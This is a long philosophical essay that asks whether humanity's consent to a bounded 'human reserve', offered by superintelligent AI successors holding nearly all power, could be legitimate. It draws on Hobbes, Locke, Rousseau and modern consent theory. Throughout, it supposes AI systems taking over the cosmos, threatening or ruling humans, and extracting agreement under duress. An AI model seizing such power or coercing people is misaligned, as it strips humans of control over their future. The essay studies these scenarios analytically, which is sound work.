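# Whether Consent Given Under Overwhelming Power Could Make a Human Reserve Legitimate

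## What a human reserve is and what consent would add

A human reserve is a bounded share of territory or resources that artificial successors set aside for human beings. These successors are AI systems that outperform people at every kind of task and have come to hold nearly all the power. The share might be the Earth, the Solar System or a galaxy, and the successors take the rest. People who write about such divisions mostly ask about outcomes, such as how large the share should be and how well anyone could live on it. A separate question is whether the division would be legitimate if the successors offered it and humanity accepted. Agreement usually changes the moral character of what follows, as when it makes a transfer of goods a sale rather than a theft. But here humanity could not have resisted the successors. Its agreement might still make the arrangement legitimate, or it might only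 help the arrangement last.

### The proposals

Baum and Owe (2022) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They propose preserving the Earth and some region around it for humans and other Earth-life, and using the rest of the reachable cosmos for "radical optimization", meaning rearranging matter to produce as much as possible of whatever has moral value. It seems good to replace humanity with something morally superior, if that is possible, but it seems outrageous to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. Because the Earth is such a small part of the cosmos, this division almost fully satisfies both intuitions. Baum and Owe find earlier versions of the idea in science fiction and in Hans Moravec's 1998 book *Robot*, and they report that in 2014 Nick Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans while converting almost everything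 else into matter arranged for pleasure.

They also make a political argument close to an argument from consent. They say a compromise that all parties accept is procedurally just because no participant has to accept something they object to. But they add that the decision would affect everything in the accessible cosmos far into the future, including beings who do not exist yet, and that most of those affected cannot take part.

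An online essay, *Sanctuary for Humans*, proposes a similar division for another reason. It argues that people who expect to die if they choose one future over another will not think straight about which is better: "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." It therefore recommends promising everyone now alive a permanent sanctuary, either the Earth or the Solar System, before deciding what to do with the rest.

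*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes a larger reserve. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Each living person could choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for any AI needed to enforce the ban. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect it. Manipulating people's choices would be forbidden, and ideally the version of each person from before AGI existed would decide.

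In all these proposals, humans draw the boundary themselves, or at least instruct the AI that will draw it. Baum and Owe imagine people telling a wish-granting genie what to do with the cosmos. This report considers the reverse case, in which the successors could already take the cosmos and humans answer yes or no to a reserve.

### How small the share is

How much the successors would give up depends on what they could otherwise reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many galaxies probes launched from the Solar System could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. The estimate is about 4.13 billion at 99 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and 116 million at 50 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg take the furthest distance a probe can travel and multiply the volume of a sphere with that radius by the density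 of bright galaxies in the observable universe. Redoing the calculation with their rounded inputs gives about 3.7 billion for the fastest probes, so "roughly four billion" is a reasonable estimate. Counts that include fainter galaxies are several times higher.

Baum and Owe put the number of stars in the Milky Way at between 10¹¹ and 10¹². Treating the lower figure as typical, and one star as one planetary system,

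4.13 × 10⁹ galaxies × 10¹¹ stars per galaxy ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

A Solar System reserve is then about one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the reachable cosmos. If that cosmos were the surface of the Earth, the reserve would cover a little over one square millimetre, and a reserve of the whole Milky Way would cover about twelve hectares. Dividing the reachable cosmos equally among the people now alive would give each person about half a galaxy, well short of the ten or so that the AGI-free proposal assumes.

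The share is tiny, but successors might still not grant it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault does not give that sum to everyone who asks. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Whether successors would care enough to give up even that much is an open question, and the problem of consent arises only if they would.

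### Comfort without control

Suppose the superintelligences offer humans the Solar System and keep their word. They could supply medicine, technology and good administration using almost none of their own resources, so life in the reserve might be as good as its matter and energy allow. But its inhabitants could never get more matter or energy. How much thinking a mind can do depends on the resources it can use, so a fixed share limits how far human beings and their descendants could ever develop. To change the terms, they would need resources that somebody else already holds. This is the argument that a small guaranteed share amounts to permanent disempowerment, however pleasant it is. A reader replying to *Sanctuary for Humans* similarly ranks continued human control over the future as a higher kind of success than survival, and a reserve would secure only survival.

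How bad that is depends partly on what people want. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes human values as "resource-satiable". Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one percent chance of a hundred. If so, the loss in well-being from holding one galaxy instead of four billion might be modest, though the loss of control would still be complete.

Bostrom also questions whether humans are entitled to expect control of everything. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings so powerful that their preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be very old civilizations elsewhere in an infinite universe, whoever is running our world as a simulation, or a god. Superintelligences that humans build later would also count. Such beings may have norms, and humans may have both moral and prudential reasons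 to respect those norms. Bostrom compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who all want the window open. You may have reason to go along with them even if you are strong enough to keep it shut. He thinks insisting that human norms prevail at all costs may be both objectionable and unwise. The host's norms might still allow each civilization some resources for its own purposes, though Bostrom does not propose a reserve for humans.

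If this is right, humanity could claim less before any negotiation began. It would not justify whatever the most powerful AI did, since Bostrom also expects good cosmic citizens to avoid illegitimate means, and successors that seized the Solar System's surroundings by force might be poor citizens themselves. His reasons for deference also depend little on agreement. He compares humanity to a new immigrant who ought to obey laws he had no part in making. If the immigrant's duty needs some further basis, the question is whether humanity's acceptance of a reserve could supply it.

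### Four things an agreement might do

Consent is valid when it releases another party from a duty owed to whoever consents. A signature is evidence of consent, but it doesn't guarantee that the consent is valid. "Humanity agreed" also leaves unclear what the agreement is supposed to have done, and there are at least four possibilities.

Consent might permit a particular act. A patient who consents to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but only for that operation, and can usually withdraw consent before it starts. The expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg describe begins with machines dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors, which on their assumptions takes a little over 31 years. If people have a claim against anyone remaking their planetary system without asking, their consent would waive that claim for that project. It would not make the successors owners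 of Mercury or Venus.

An agreement might instead transfer a holding, as a sale does. The seller's later regrets would not undo the transfer, and the seller's children would inherit no claim. But a transfer works only if the seller had something to transfer, and humanity has hardly reached anything beyond the Solar System. Another reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* objects that nobody's "share of the universe" is a fixed quantity that someone could have settled in advance. On that view, humans who signed would be giving up whatever claim they had to a fair chance at the galaxies, rather than the galaxies themselves, and such a claim is a much less familiar kind of property.

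Promises would also bind the parties in the future. The successors would promise to stay out of the reserve, and humans might promise never to settle beyond it or build a rival AI. Unlike someone who had only given permission, a party that had made a promise would wrong the other side by changing course. These promises would have to hold for longer than any human institution has lasted.

Finally, an agreement might confer authority to rule, which means a standing power to create new duties that the agreement didn't list. The AGI-free galaxy suggests that even a reserve meant to leave people alone would involve this kind of authority. The AIs that enforce the ban would probably have to stay more capable than the galaxy's inhabitants forever. They would also have to interpret the ban as circumstances changed, for instance by deciding how much technology people may add to their own brains before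 the result counts as AGI, and anyone who moved there would have to live under those rulings.

A single act of consent could do some of these things without doing all of them. People might permit the dismantling of Mercury without accepting the successors as their government. They might also be entitled to make promises for themselves but not to sell what belongs to their descendants.

### Legitimate and stable

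An arrangement is legitimate, as the term is used here, if it is morally rightful, so that the people living under it have no standing complaint against its existence or against anyone who upholds it. It is stable if it is likely to last because neither side gains by upsetting it. People often confuse legitimacy with stability because a settlement that has lasted a long time starts to look rightful.

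John Rawls drew a related contrast in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He called an arrangement that rests on interest alone a modus vivendi, and his model was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. The states set terms that neither would gain by breaking, so both keep the treaty. Yet each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change. The peace lasts only as long as the balance of power and interests that produced it. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into principled acceptance, though nothing in the treaty guarantees that it will.

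A human reserve could be stable even without a balance of power, as Thompson (2025) shows in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and chooses between buying resources from people and stealing them. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, second best if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. It therefore trades as long as humans lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it.

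Thompson then removes humanity's advantages one at a time. If people cannot punish the AI but can flee to a rival, it limits what it takes so that they stay. If they are trapped with a single, patient AI, it still lets them keep part of what they produce, because taking too much now would leave less to take later. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity may have to compensate people in advance, because they can threaten to produce only enough to live on.

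The case of the trapped humans shows that an arrangement can be stable without being legitimate. The AI behaves, in Thompson's phrase, like a "rational autocrat", and the arrangement can last indefinitely although nobody has agreed to it and the AI is taking what belongs to others. But this result does not fully apply to a reserve. Thompson's AI holds back because people make things it wants. Successors that could do everything better than people would have no such motive, so a reserve would have to depend on how little it took from them, on their values, or on their keeping a promise.

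An agreement could make a reserve more stable even if the consent to it isn't valid. When both sides have acknowledged a boundary, each has a clearer idea of what the other will treat as a breach, which can be true even if one side signed out of fear. People who have signed may also be less inclined to sabotage.

### One offer in four versions

The terms stay the same throughout. Humanity keeps the Solar System permanently, and the successors promise to stay out of it. Humanity accepts that the successors take everything else. Only the source of the pressure and the consequences of refusing vary.

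Two terms help in comparing the versions. Duress is pressure that works by making refusal harmful to whoever refuses, whether through a threat, a known disposition or surrounding danger. The refusal baseline is what the weaker party is entitled to if it refuses, and whether an offer counts as a threat or a benefit depends on how it compares with that baseline. The baseline is a moral standard, so it can differ from what would probably happen after a refusal. Someone who refuses a robber may well lose both wallet and life, but is entitled to keep both.

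In the threat version, the successors announce that they will attack humans or remove them from the Solar System if humans refuse. Humanity signs to avoid this. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that this kind of fear does not cancel consent.

In the silent-power version, the successors explain the terms and ask for an answer, perhaps very politely, without making threats. But everyone knows the successors could punish a refusal, and humans have no way to find out whether they would.

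In the protection version, the danger comes from a rival group of AI systems that is on its way to strip the Solar System for materials. Humans cannot stop the rivals, and the successors did not send them and do not control them. The successors offer to keep the rivals out if humanity accepts the terms.

In the unconditional version, humans keep the Solar System and the successors defend its boundary, whether or not humans sign. The successors ask only that humanity accept their taking the rest. Of the four versions, this is the closest to *Sanctuary for Humans*, where the guarantee comes first so that people can think about everything else without fearing for their lives. Humans who refuse lose nothing they already have, but they still cannot stop the successors from taking the other galaxies.

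## Hobbes's argument that fear does not cancel consent

Consent looks weakest in the threat version of the offer, where humanity signs to avoid an attack. Thomas Hobbes thought a promise made for that reason is still binding. If he was right, pressure can hardly invalidate consent in the other three versions either.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes begins with people who have no government. He describes them as nearly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Each has a "right of nature", a liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive, and it extends to everything, including other people's bodies. This right places no duty on anyone else. Luban (2018), in *Hobbesian Slavery*, stresses how much this differs from the usual idea of a right, in which one person's right not to be enslaved means that others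 must not enslave him. In Hobbes's state of nature, two people can both have a right to the same field, and neither wrongs the other by taking it.

Giving up a right, then, can only mean getting out of somebody's way. The recipient gains no new right but has one fewer competitor. This answers one objection to the reserve, that humanity could hardly sell galaxies it has never reached. On Hobbes's account, humanity doesn't need to own them. Humans have a liberty to use the galaxies, as everybody does, and can lay that liberty down.

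### Ransoms, thieves and a weaker prince

Hobbes defines a covenant as a contract in which at least one side will perform later and the other trusts it to do so. In Chapter XIV of *Leviathan*, he holds that "Covenants entred into by fear, in the condition of meer Nature, are obligatory." In his view, prisoners of war released on a promise of ransom must pay it. A weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even under a government, a man who promises a thief money in exchange for his freedom must pay until the civil law discharges him.

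Hobbes reasons the same way in each case. The captor spares the prisoner's life in return for a promise of money, so each side receives something. No law in the state of nature forbids paying a ransom. Whatever a person may do without obligation, he may also covenant to do out of fear, and "what I lawfully Covenant, I cannot lawfully break." For Hobbes, the prisoner's fear explains why he promised but doesn't make the promise less binding.

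Hobbes's argument works only if people who act from fear act voluntarily, which he defends in Chapter XXI. He defines liberty there as the absence of external obstacles to motion, so "Feare and Liberty are consistent". A man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink does it "very willingly" and could refuse, as could a man who pays a debt only because he fears prison. For Hobbes, an act of will is the last step in deliberating, and a threat is one more thing to deliberate about. A prisoner who thinks it over and signs has therefore acted, whereas one whose hand the captor seized and pushed across the paper would have done nothing and so promised nothing.

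Hobbes does think, however, that some promises cannot be made. He assumes that every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, and he cannot see what good anyone could get from lying still while an attacker kills him. So a covenant not to defend oneself against force is always void, as is a covenant not to resist wounds, chains or imprisonment. A man can agree that his enemy may kill him if he breaks his word, but he can't agree not to fight back when the enemy comes to kill him. Humans could therefore covenant to stay in the Solar System on pain of death, but they would remain free to resist the penalty. A promise never to build a rival AI is harder to classify. It gives up a weapon rather than the right of self-defence, and Hobbes thinks that everybody has to lay down some natural liberty for the sake of peace. But if a rival AI were humanity's only possible defence, promising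 never to build one might amount to giving up that right.

### What the vanquished agree to

A reserve might involve more than a single promise, since successors who guard its boundary forever may also end up ruling the people inside. Hobbes discusses this kind of rule in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. He says a government can arise "by institution", when people fear one another and choose someone to protect them all, or "by acquisition", when "they subject themselves to him they are afraid of." In both cases they authorise everything the ruler does, and the ruler gets the same powers.

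Hobbes argues that a victor's right to rule comes from a covenant that the defeated make to escape immediate death, rather than from winning the war: "It is not therefore the victory that giveth the right of dominion". The defeated agree, in words or by some other sufficient sign, that the victor may use them as he pleases as long as he allows them life and bodily liberty. Until they agree to this, they owe him nothing.

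Hobbes then distinguishes the servant, who has covenanted, from the captive, whom the victor keeps in prison or in bonds while deciding his fate. Captives "have no obligation at all", and may justly break out, kill their master or carry him off. The servant has promised not to run away or attack his master, and the master trusts him to go unchained. A soldier who surrenders and receives quarter is not yet a servant, because the victor has only postponed the decision about his life. The soldier owes service once the victor trusts him with his liberty.

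Luban finds the doctrine that slaves may resist by force in all of Hobbes's major political works, despite Hobbes's reputation for authoritarianism. Some readers think the doctrine applies to almost no one, because nearly anyone in servitude could count as a servant who has tacitly agreed. Luban argues that Hobbes counted more people as slaves than those in literal chains. So some people under another's power have consented to nothing, and Hobbes identifies them by whether the master trusts them as well as by what they said.

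### Why fear should make no difference

Hobbes has several independent arguments that fear does not cancel consent. His argument from voluntariness shows that a frightened person can make a promise, but it doesn't show that every promise creates a duty. A person can voluntarily promise to commit a murder, and hardly anyone thinks that he must then do it.

In chapter 20 Hobbes adds that if fear of death or violence voided covenants, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey, which he regards as absurd, because fear is the reason people set up commonwealths. The argument refutes the view that fear always voids a promise, but it doesn't show that fear never does. Someone could hold that fear voids a promise when the person who receives the promise created the fear in order to get it. Under this rule, covenants that set up a government by institution would still bind, since the founders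 fear each other and not the ruler they choose, but covenants made with a conqueror would not. Hobbes could answer that few real states began by institution, but David Hume accepted a similar claim in the next century and concluded that political duties must rest on something other than consent.

Scholars disagree about how similar Hobbes thought government by institution and government by conquest were. In the European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye*, Hoye replies to the common view that the two don't really differ because both rest on fear. He finds a fundamental distinction between them in chapter 12. If he is right, Hobbes's theory gives less support to a conqueror's rule than chapter 20 suggests, and less support to a reserve that humans accept under threat.

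Another argument is that if extorted promises didn't bind, captors would kill their prisoners instead of trusting them to find a ransom, and enemies could never make peace. This is a serious consideration for the reserve, because if nothing humans said under pressure could count, the successors would have one less reason to make an offer. But even if paying ransoms is useful, that doesn't give captors a right to take prisoners, and when ransoms are reliably paid, captors are encouraged to take more.

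*Leviathan* also contains a defence of government that hardly uses consent. *Hobbes's Lesser Evil Argument for Political Authority* locates it mainly in chapter 20, where Hobbes admits that absolute rule has bad consequences but replies that the perpetual war that comes without it is much worse. Applied to the reserve, this argument does not depend on anyone having signed an agreement. It is strongest in the protection version, where rivals really would strip the Solar System for materials. It is weak in the threat version, because the successors could remove the greater evil by not attacking.

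In *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, Daniel Luban (2024) defends Hobbes's doctrine on coerced agreements. He traces it largely to Aristotle and says that Hobbes reworked it between his early books and *Leviathan*, after the English Civil War had made its political implications striking. Luban argues that the doctrine withstands the most common objections and is politically better than the commonsense views we have inherited from Hobbes's critics. In an interview with Alexander Collin, he explained part of its appeal by pointing out that people commonly draw a sharp line between free and coerced action, and then treat whatever they count as free as innocent. Luban thinks coercion is present throughout ordinary economic life. He sides with the American legal theorist Robert Hale, who held that no economic system could be free of coercion, so the choice is how to distribute it and who ends up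 with practical power to pursue their goals.

That is a good reason to distrust the sharp line, but it makes voluntariness very easy to establish. Luban accepts that on Hobbes's view handing a wallet to a highwayman is a kind of voluntary contract. If so, the fact that humanity signed voluntarily is almost no evidence that the arrangement is acceptable. He also points out that Aristotle thought an act had to be voluntary before anyone could praise or blame it, but didn't think voluntariness was the most important thing to judge it by. Anyone who follows Luban here should ask how much humans could do with what they kept, rather than whether they signed freely.

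The argument also depends on what kind of duty a Hobbesian promise creates. If people ought to keep covenants only because doing so serves their interests, then humanity's agreement would help make the reserve stable but no more legitimate. Eggers (2009), in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes*, examines the opposing interpretation, which he finds in Brian Barry, D. D. Raphael and Bernd Ludwig, that the duty to keep a covenant differs in kind from the prudential duty to follow the laws of nature. According to a review by Bello (2016), Luciano Venezia also rejects the purely self-interested reading, at least for the duty to obey the law. Only readings like these give Hobbes an argument about legitimacy, so it is fair to assume one of them when testing his argument against his critics.

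### Locke and the deeds signed at knifepoint

John Locke, writing a generation later, imagines a robber who breaks into a house, holds a dagger to the owner's throat and makes him seal deeds transferring his estate. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke says the deeds give the robber no title, and an unjust conqueror who forces people to submit gains none either. He adds that the conqueror's larger following only makes the crime worse.

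Locke expects defenders of conquest to say that the conquered agreed. He replies that this admits the conqueror needs their agreement, so the question is whether promises extorted by force "without right" can bind. He says "they bind not at all". Someone who takes a horse by force must return it at once, and the owner may take it back. Likewise, someone who forces a promise from another must release him from it, and if he doesn't, the victim may decide for himself whether to keep it. The law of nature, he argues, cannot create a duty through a violation of that law. The victim's having spoken the words does not make the promise binding, any more than taking out his own purse and handing it to a thief gives the thief a right to it.

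A Hobbesian can reply that Locke's examples already assume property. In the state of nature nobody owns the horse or the house, so there is nothing to give back. Where there is a government, and so property, Hobbes agrees that the law can cancel the promise. The disagreement is then about whether people have claims on each other before any government exists. Locke thinks they do, beginning with a right to freedom over their own persons, while Hobbes thinks they have only liberties.

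Hobbes's position is hard to accept when applied to the reserve. It implies that successors who threatened to kill everyone on Earth would not owe people their lives, and that sparing them would be something given in exchange for their consent. Most people would say that humans have a claim not to be killed, whether or not anyone powerful has promised to respect it. Their claim to the rest of the Solar System is less obvious, and their claim to distant galaxies much less so. But a threat to people's lives is enough for Locke's argument to apply, whatever they sign away in response.

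Locke's argument applies only when someone uses force wrongfully, so it doesn't cover every version of the offer. In the protection version the successors use no force against humans, and in the unconditional version they leave the Solar System alone whatever humans answer. The silent-power version is harder to place. Locke writes about conquered people with "a sword at their breasts", and it is unclear what he would say about power that everyone can see but nobody has used or threatened to use.

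Locke's theory suits humanity much better than Hobbes's on two further points. Hobbes holds that whoever has dominion over a man also has dominion over his children and grandchildren. Locke holds that a father's submission cannot bind his children, and that the descendants of people who lost their land to an unjust conqueror keep a right to it until their rulers let them live under a government they freely choose. Almost everyone who ever lived in a reserve would be a descendant of those who signed. Locke also thinks that a conqueror's own promises bind him. If he grants someone a thousand acres, to him and his heirs forever, he can't take the land back just because he is still strong enough to. Otherwise all contracts would last only until one side had the power to break them. Locke says that grants and promises bind even an omnipotent being. So if the successors extorted the agreement,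 on Locke's view they would still have to stay out of the Solar System, but humans would not have to keep their side.

### Rousseau and the empty bargain

Hobbes treats sparing the loser's life as one half of a trade. Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the loser neither chooses nor gets anything in return.

Rousseau says that yielding to force is "an act of necessity, not of will", or at most an act of prudence. If force created a right, whoever became strongest next would gain that right, and people could legitimately disobey as soon as they could get away with it. A robber with a pistol can make a traveller surrender his purse, but the traveller has no duty in conscience to give it up if he can keep it.

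Hobbes can answer most of this. He agrees that victory alone obliges nobody, which is why he insists on a covenant. An act of prudence is a choice made for a reason, which is all he means by an act of will. He would even accept that obligation can end when power does, since Chapter XXI of *Leviathan* says a subject's duty lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect him.

Rousseau's objection to the trade itself is stronger. Hobbes's victor spares the loser's life in exchange for obedience, which assumes he was free to take it. Rousseau replies that soldiers who lay down their arms stop being enemies and become simply men again, so nobody has a right to kill them. The exchange is unfair because the victor is trading a right he doesn't have. Even if he did have it, Rousseau continues, he does the loser no favour by taking his labour instead. He has found a more profitable way to destroy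 an enemy, and the state of war continues despite the agreement.

Hobbes would have to say again that in the state of nature the victor may kill, and so gives up something real when he doesn't. Locke and Rousseau therefore make the same objection to him. Both think that the loser was already entitled to the life the victor offers to spare, and that giving someone what he is already owed cannot oblige him to obey. If they are right, the refusal baseline is what matters, and fear is important mainly as a sign that someone may have pushed the offer below it.

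Rousseau also argues that some bargains are empty because of their terms. A master who can demand everything from his slave can owe him nothing, since anything the slave might claim already belongs to the master. He parodies such a contract as one "wholly at your expense and wholly to my advantage", which both parties must keep only as long as the master likes. The human reserve seems different because humanity gets a Solar System, but that is secure only if the promise binds the successors. If they may redraw the boundary whenever they like, humans will have given up the galaxies in return for permission to stay where they are until the successors decide otherwise. Whether Hobbes's own theory can rule this out is a separate question from whether he can answer Locke.

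### What submission would secure

If fear does not cancel consent, and humanity becomes the successors' subject in the way Hobbes describes, then the agreement binds humans. It is much harder to find anything in his theory that would bind the successors to keep their side.

Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that a sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects. He cannot make one with the people as a whole, because they are not a single party until they have a sovereign. If he makes one with each person separately, those covenants become void once he is in power, because every subject has by then authorised whatever the sovereign does, and a subject who complained of a breach would be complaining of his own act. There would also be no judge to decide whether the sovereign had broken his word, so a dispute would lead back to war. Hobbes makes this argument about governments by institution, but in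 chapter 20 he gives conquerors the same rights for the same reasons.

Subjects' property is not secure against the sovereign either. The sovereign makes the rules about what belongs to whom, and those rules protect subjects from each other. A subject can sue the sovereign over land under an existing law, before judges whom the sovereign appoints. But if the sovereign takes the land by virtue of his power, the subject cannot sue, and a conqueror may use his servants' goods, labour and children as often as he thinks fit. He can act wickedly in doing so. Hobbes's example is King David, who sinned against God by having the innocent Uriah killed but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

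A Hobbesian subject therefore cannot have a bounded, guaranteed share. Hobbes says that if a sovereign grants a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for his subjects' safety, the grant is void, on the assumption that he didn't understand what he was granting. Even if the successors wrote the guarantee into the agreement, they could later decide that a human-controlled Solar System was a gap in their defences and say the guarantee had never had any force. The agreement could rule this out only if the successors renounced sovereignty over the Solar System directly and in plain terms.

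Hobbes reassures subjects that rulers gain nothing by weakening them, because a ruler's strength consists in his subjects' vigour. This self-interest may restrain a king who needs soldiers and taxes, but like that of Thompson's AI, it doesn't protect people whose work the ruler doesn't need.

A minimum remains, because the conquered agreed to serve only as long as they had life and bodily liberty. If the successors took those away, or could no longer protect humans, the duty to obey would end. The condition of bodily liberty matters for a reserve because Hobbes says that whatever is "tyed, or environed", so that it can move only within a certain space, lacks the liberty to go further. If the successors sealed the Solar System so that nothing could leave, its inhabitants might count as prisoners, even if they were comfortable, and prisoners owe nothing because nobody trusts them. A promise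 not to leave would bind humanity if the successors left the way open and relied on that promise. Hobbes was thinking of cells and fetters, and applying his idea of imprisonment to the whole Solar System may stretch it too far. But on his principles, consent does not support a boundary that depends on physical barriers.

### A treaty with nobody to enforce it

The successors might instead renounce any claim to rule and deal with humanity as one state deals with another. Humans would then keep whatever rights they hadn't given up, and the agreement would resemble Hobbes's example of a weaker prince making peace with a stronger one.

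Hobbes says that a covenant in which each side trusts the other to perform later is void "upon any reasonable suspition" if there is no common power over both. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. But the cause of the suspicion must arise after the covenant, since a fear that didn't stop someone from promising can't excuse him from performing. If humanity signed with full knowledge of the successors' power, it could not later cite that power as its reason for withdrawing. It would need a new cause for suspicion, such as machines gathering at the edge of the Solar System.

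A reserve agreement is more exposed to this rule than a ransom is. A captor has done his part once he releases the prisoner, and only the prisoner still has an obligation to meet. Under a reserve agreement, the successors must keep staying away and humans must keep remaining inside. Each side always has to trust the other's future conduct, so new suspicions can arise for as long as the agreement lasts. In the state of nature, each side also judges whether its own fears are justified. Successors who detected a human laboratory working on advanced AI could declare themselves released and act on it, while humans who declared themselves released could do very little about it.

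The unconditional version avoids pressure better than the others, but Hobbes would call it a free gift, because humans keep the Solar System whatever they answer and the successors get nothing in exchange. He holds that a bare promise of a future gift doesn't oblige the giver. Saying "I will give it to you tomorrow" transfers nothing, although "I give it to you now, for delivery tomorrow" does. The successors would therefore have to grant the Solar System in the present tense, or show by some other sign that they meant to part with the right to it. If they merely said they would leave humans alone, they would have promised less than in the other versions.

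Humanity might not qualify as a commonwealth in Hobbes's sense. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he says that a group is not a commonwealth unless an enemy would have to risk a war to subdue it. When people are plainly too weak to defend themselves even together, each may flee or submit as he thinks best, like a few soldiers surprised by an army. If successors could take the Solar System at no risk, they would therefore be dealing with a crowd of individuals rather than a weaker prince. A government that signed for everyone would be signing for people who had each recovered the right to make their own terms.

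### When power is irresistible

Hobbes built his theory for people who can hurt each other. Their near-equality makes the state of nature dangerous, and that danger gives everybody a reason to covenant. Even a conqueror needs his new subjects to agree, because he has to sleep and can't keep them all in chains, but the successors may not need human agreement.

In *Chapter XXXI*, Hobbes considers a ruler in that position. He derives God's right to govern and afflict people from God's irresistible power, not from his having created them. By nature, he reasons, everyone had a right to rule everyone else. No one was strong enough to enforce it, so for their own safety people laid the right aside and set up sovereigns by common consent. If any man's power had been irresistible, he would have had no reason to lay his right aside, and could have ruled and defended everyone at his own discretion.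 To those with such power "the dominion of all men adhaereth naturally". Hobbes states this generally before applying it to God, so it seems to cover successors whom nobody could resist.

Much depends on whether the successors' power is irresistible or only very great. Hobbes thought that people in the state of nature discover who is stronger only by fighting. Humans who could still sabotage the successors' machines, or help a rival, would have some resistance to give up, so the successors would gain something from a covenant with them. They would gain less as the gap in power widened. When the gap is wide enough, Hobbes sometimes presumes consent. He writes of an infant and the mother who could have abandoned it that everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. By that standard, the silent-power version would hardly need a signature, because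 the successors' ability to destroy humanity would be a sufficient sign that humanity had agreed.

Consent might still have one function when the successors' power is irresistible. In *Chapter XXI*, Hobbes says that a person's obligations all arise from his own acts, and Hobbes's natural rights put no duties on others. Together, these suggest that irresistible successors would do humans no injustice by ruling them, and that humans who had never agreed would do no injustice by resisting. An agreement would take away the humans' liberty to resist but leave the successors as free as before. The reserve would then be legitimate in the sense that humans had no valid complaint against it, but they would also have had no valid complaint before they signed, or if the successors had offered them no reserve at all.

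## When pressure invalidates consent

Locke and Rousseau both answered Hobbes by pointing to what the victim already had a right to. Philosophers writing about consent today have mostly built on that reply, and have worked out in more detail which kinds of pressure invalidate consent and why.

In the threat version of the offer, the successors never attack if humanity signs. White (2015), in *On the moral objection to coercion*, discusses a similar case in which Green threatens to beat Brown up if he goes to Malibu, and Brown stays away. The beating would have been wrong, but it never happens, so it is hard to say how Green has wronged him. White's answer, as Dougherty (2020) summarizes it in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, is that people should be able to choose on the assumption that others will act permissibly whatever they choose. Brown can't do that, because whether Green assaults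 him depends on where he goes. Humanity would be in the same position, because whether the successors committed mass killing would depend on how it answered their offer about the galaxies.

This explains why the threat is wrong, but not why the consent is invalid. Most of the literature on that question is about consent that gives permission. In the case of the reserve, humans would be releasing the successors from any duty they have not to take the rest of the cosmos. The conditions that invalidate a promise might be different.

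### Equal pressure, different results

The obvious explanation for why pressure invalidates consent is that people under pressure don't act voluntarily enough. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) tests this with two cases. An unfashionable customer wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In the first case, he tells the owner that if she keeps him out, he will stop coming and the club will lose $1,000 in profit. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours if she keeps him out, which would also cost the club $1,000. She lets him in both times.

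The club owner's consent is valid when customers threaten a boycott but invalid when they threaten slander, even though she has as much at stake and acts just as voluntarily in both cases. The difference is that customers are entitled to take their business elsewhere but not to spread lies about the club. So even if Hobbes is right that frightened people act voluntarily, that doesn't make their consent valid. Someone might define "voluntary" as free from coercion, which would make the owner's consent in the slander case involuntary. Dougherty replies that this only repeats that she consented under duress.

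Harry Frankfurt's subtler proposal is that coercion undermines people's autonomy because they don't want to act on the motive that moves them. But as Dougherty notes, White and Japa Pallikkathayil have both pointed out that victims often do endorse giving in under the circumstances. Enoch (2024) adds in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that victims may even be proud of having responded in the safest way for everyone. People who vote for the reserve under threat might likewise be clear-headed and glad afterwards that they did, and their consent might still be invalid.

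### Refusal baselines

If the difference between the boycott and the slander is moral, then a theory of duress has to start from what people are entitled to if they refuse. Robert Nozick made this idea central in a 1969 essay on coercion. In his best-known example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual mornings, but a threat compared with what he has a right to. Nozick thought the second comparison was the relevant one here because the slave himself would prefer it.

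Enoch gives a more everyday pair of cases. In the first, a drug company will let you have a medicine you need to stay alive only if you pay for it. In the second, a thief steals the medicine from you and sells it back. You need it equally badly in both cases, but only the thief coerces you, because you were already entitled to the medicine he stole.

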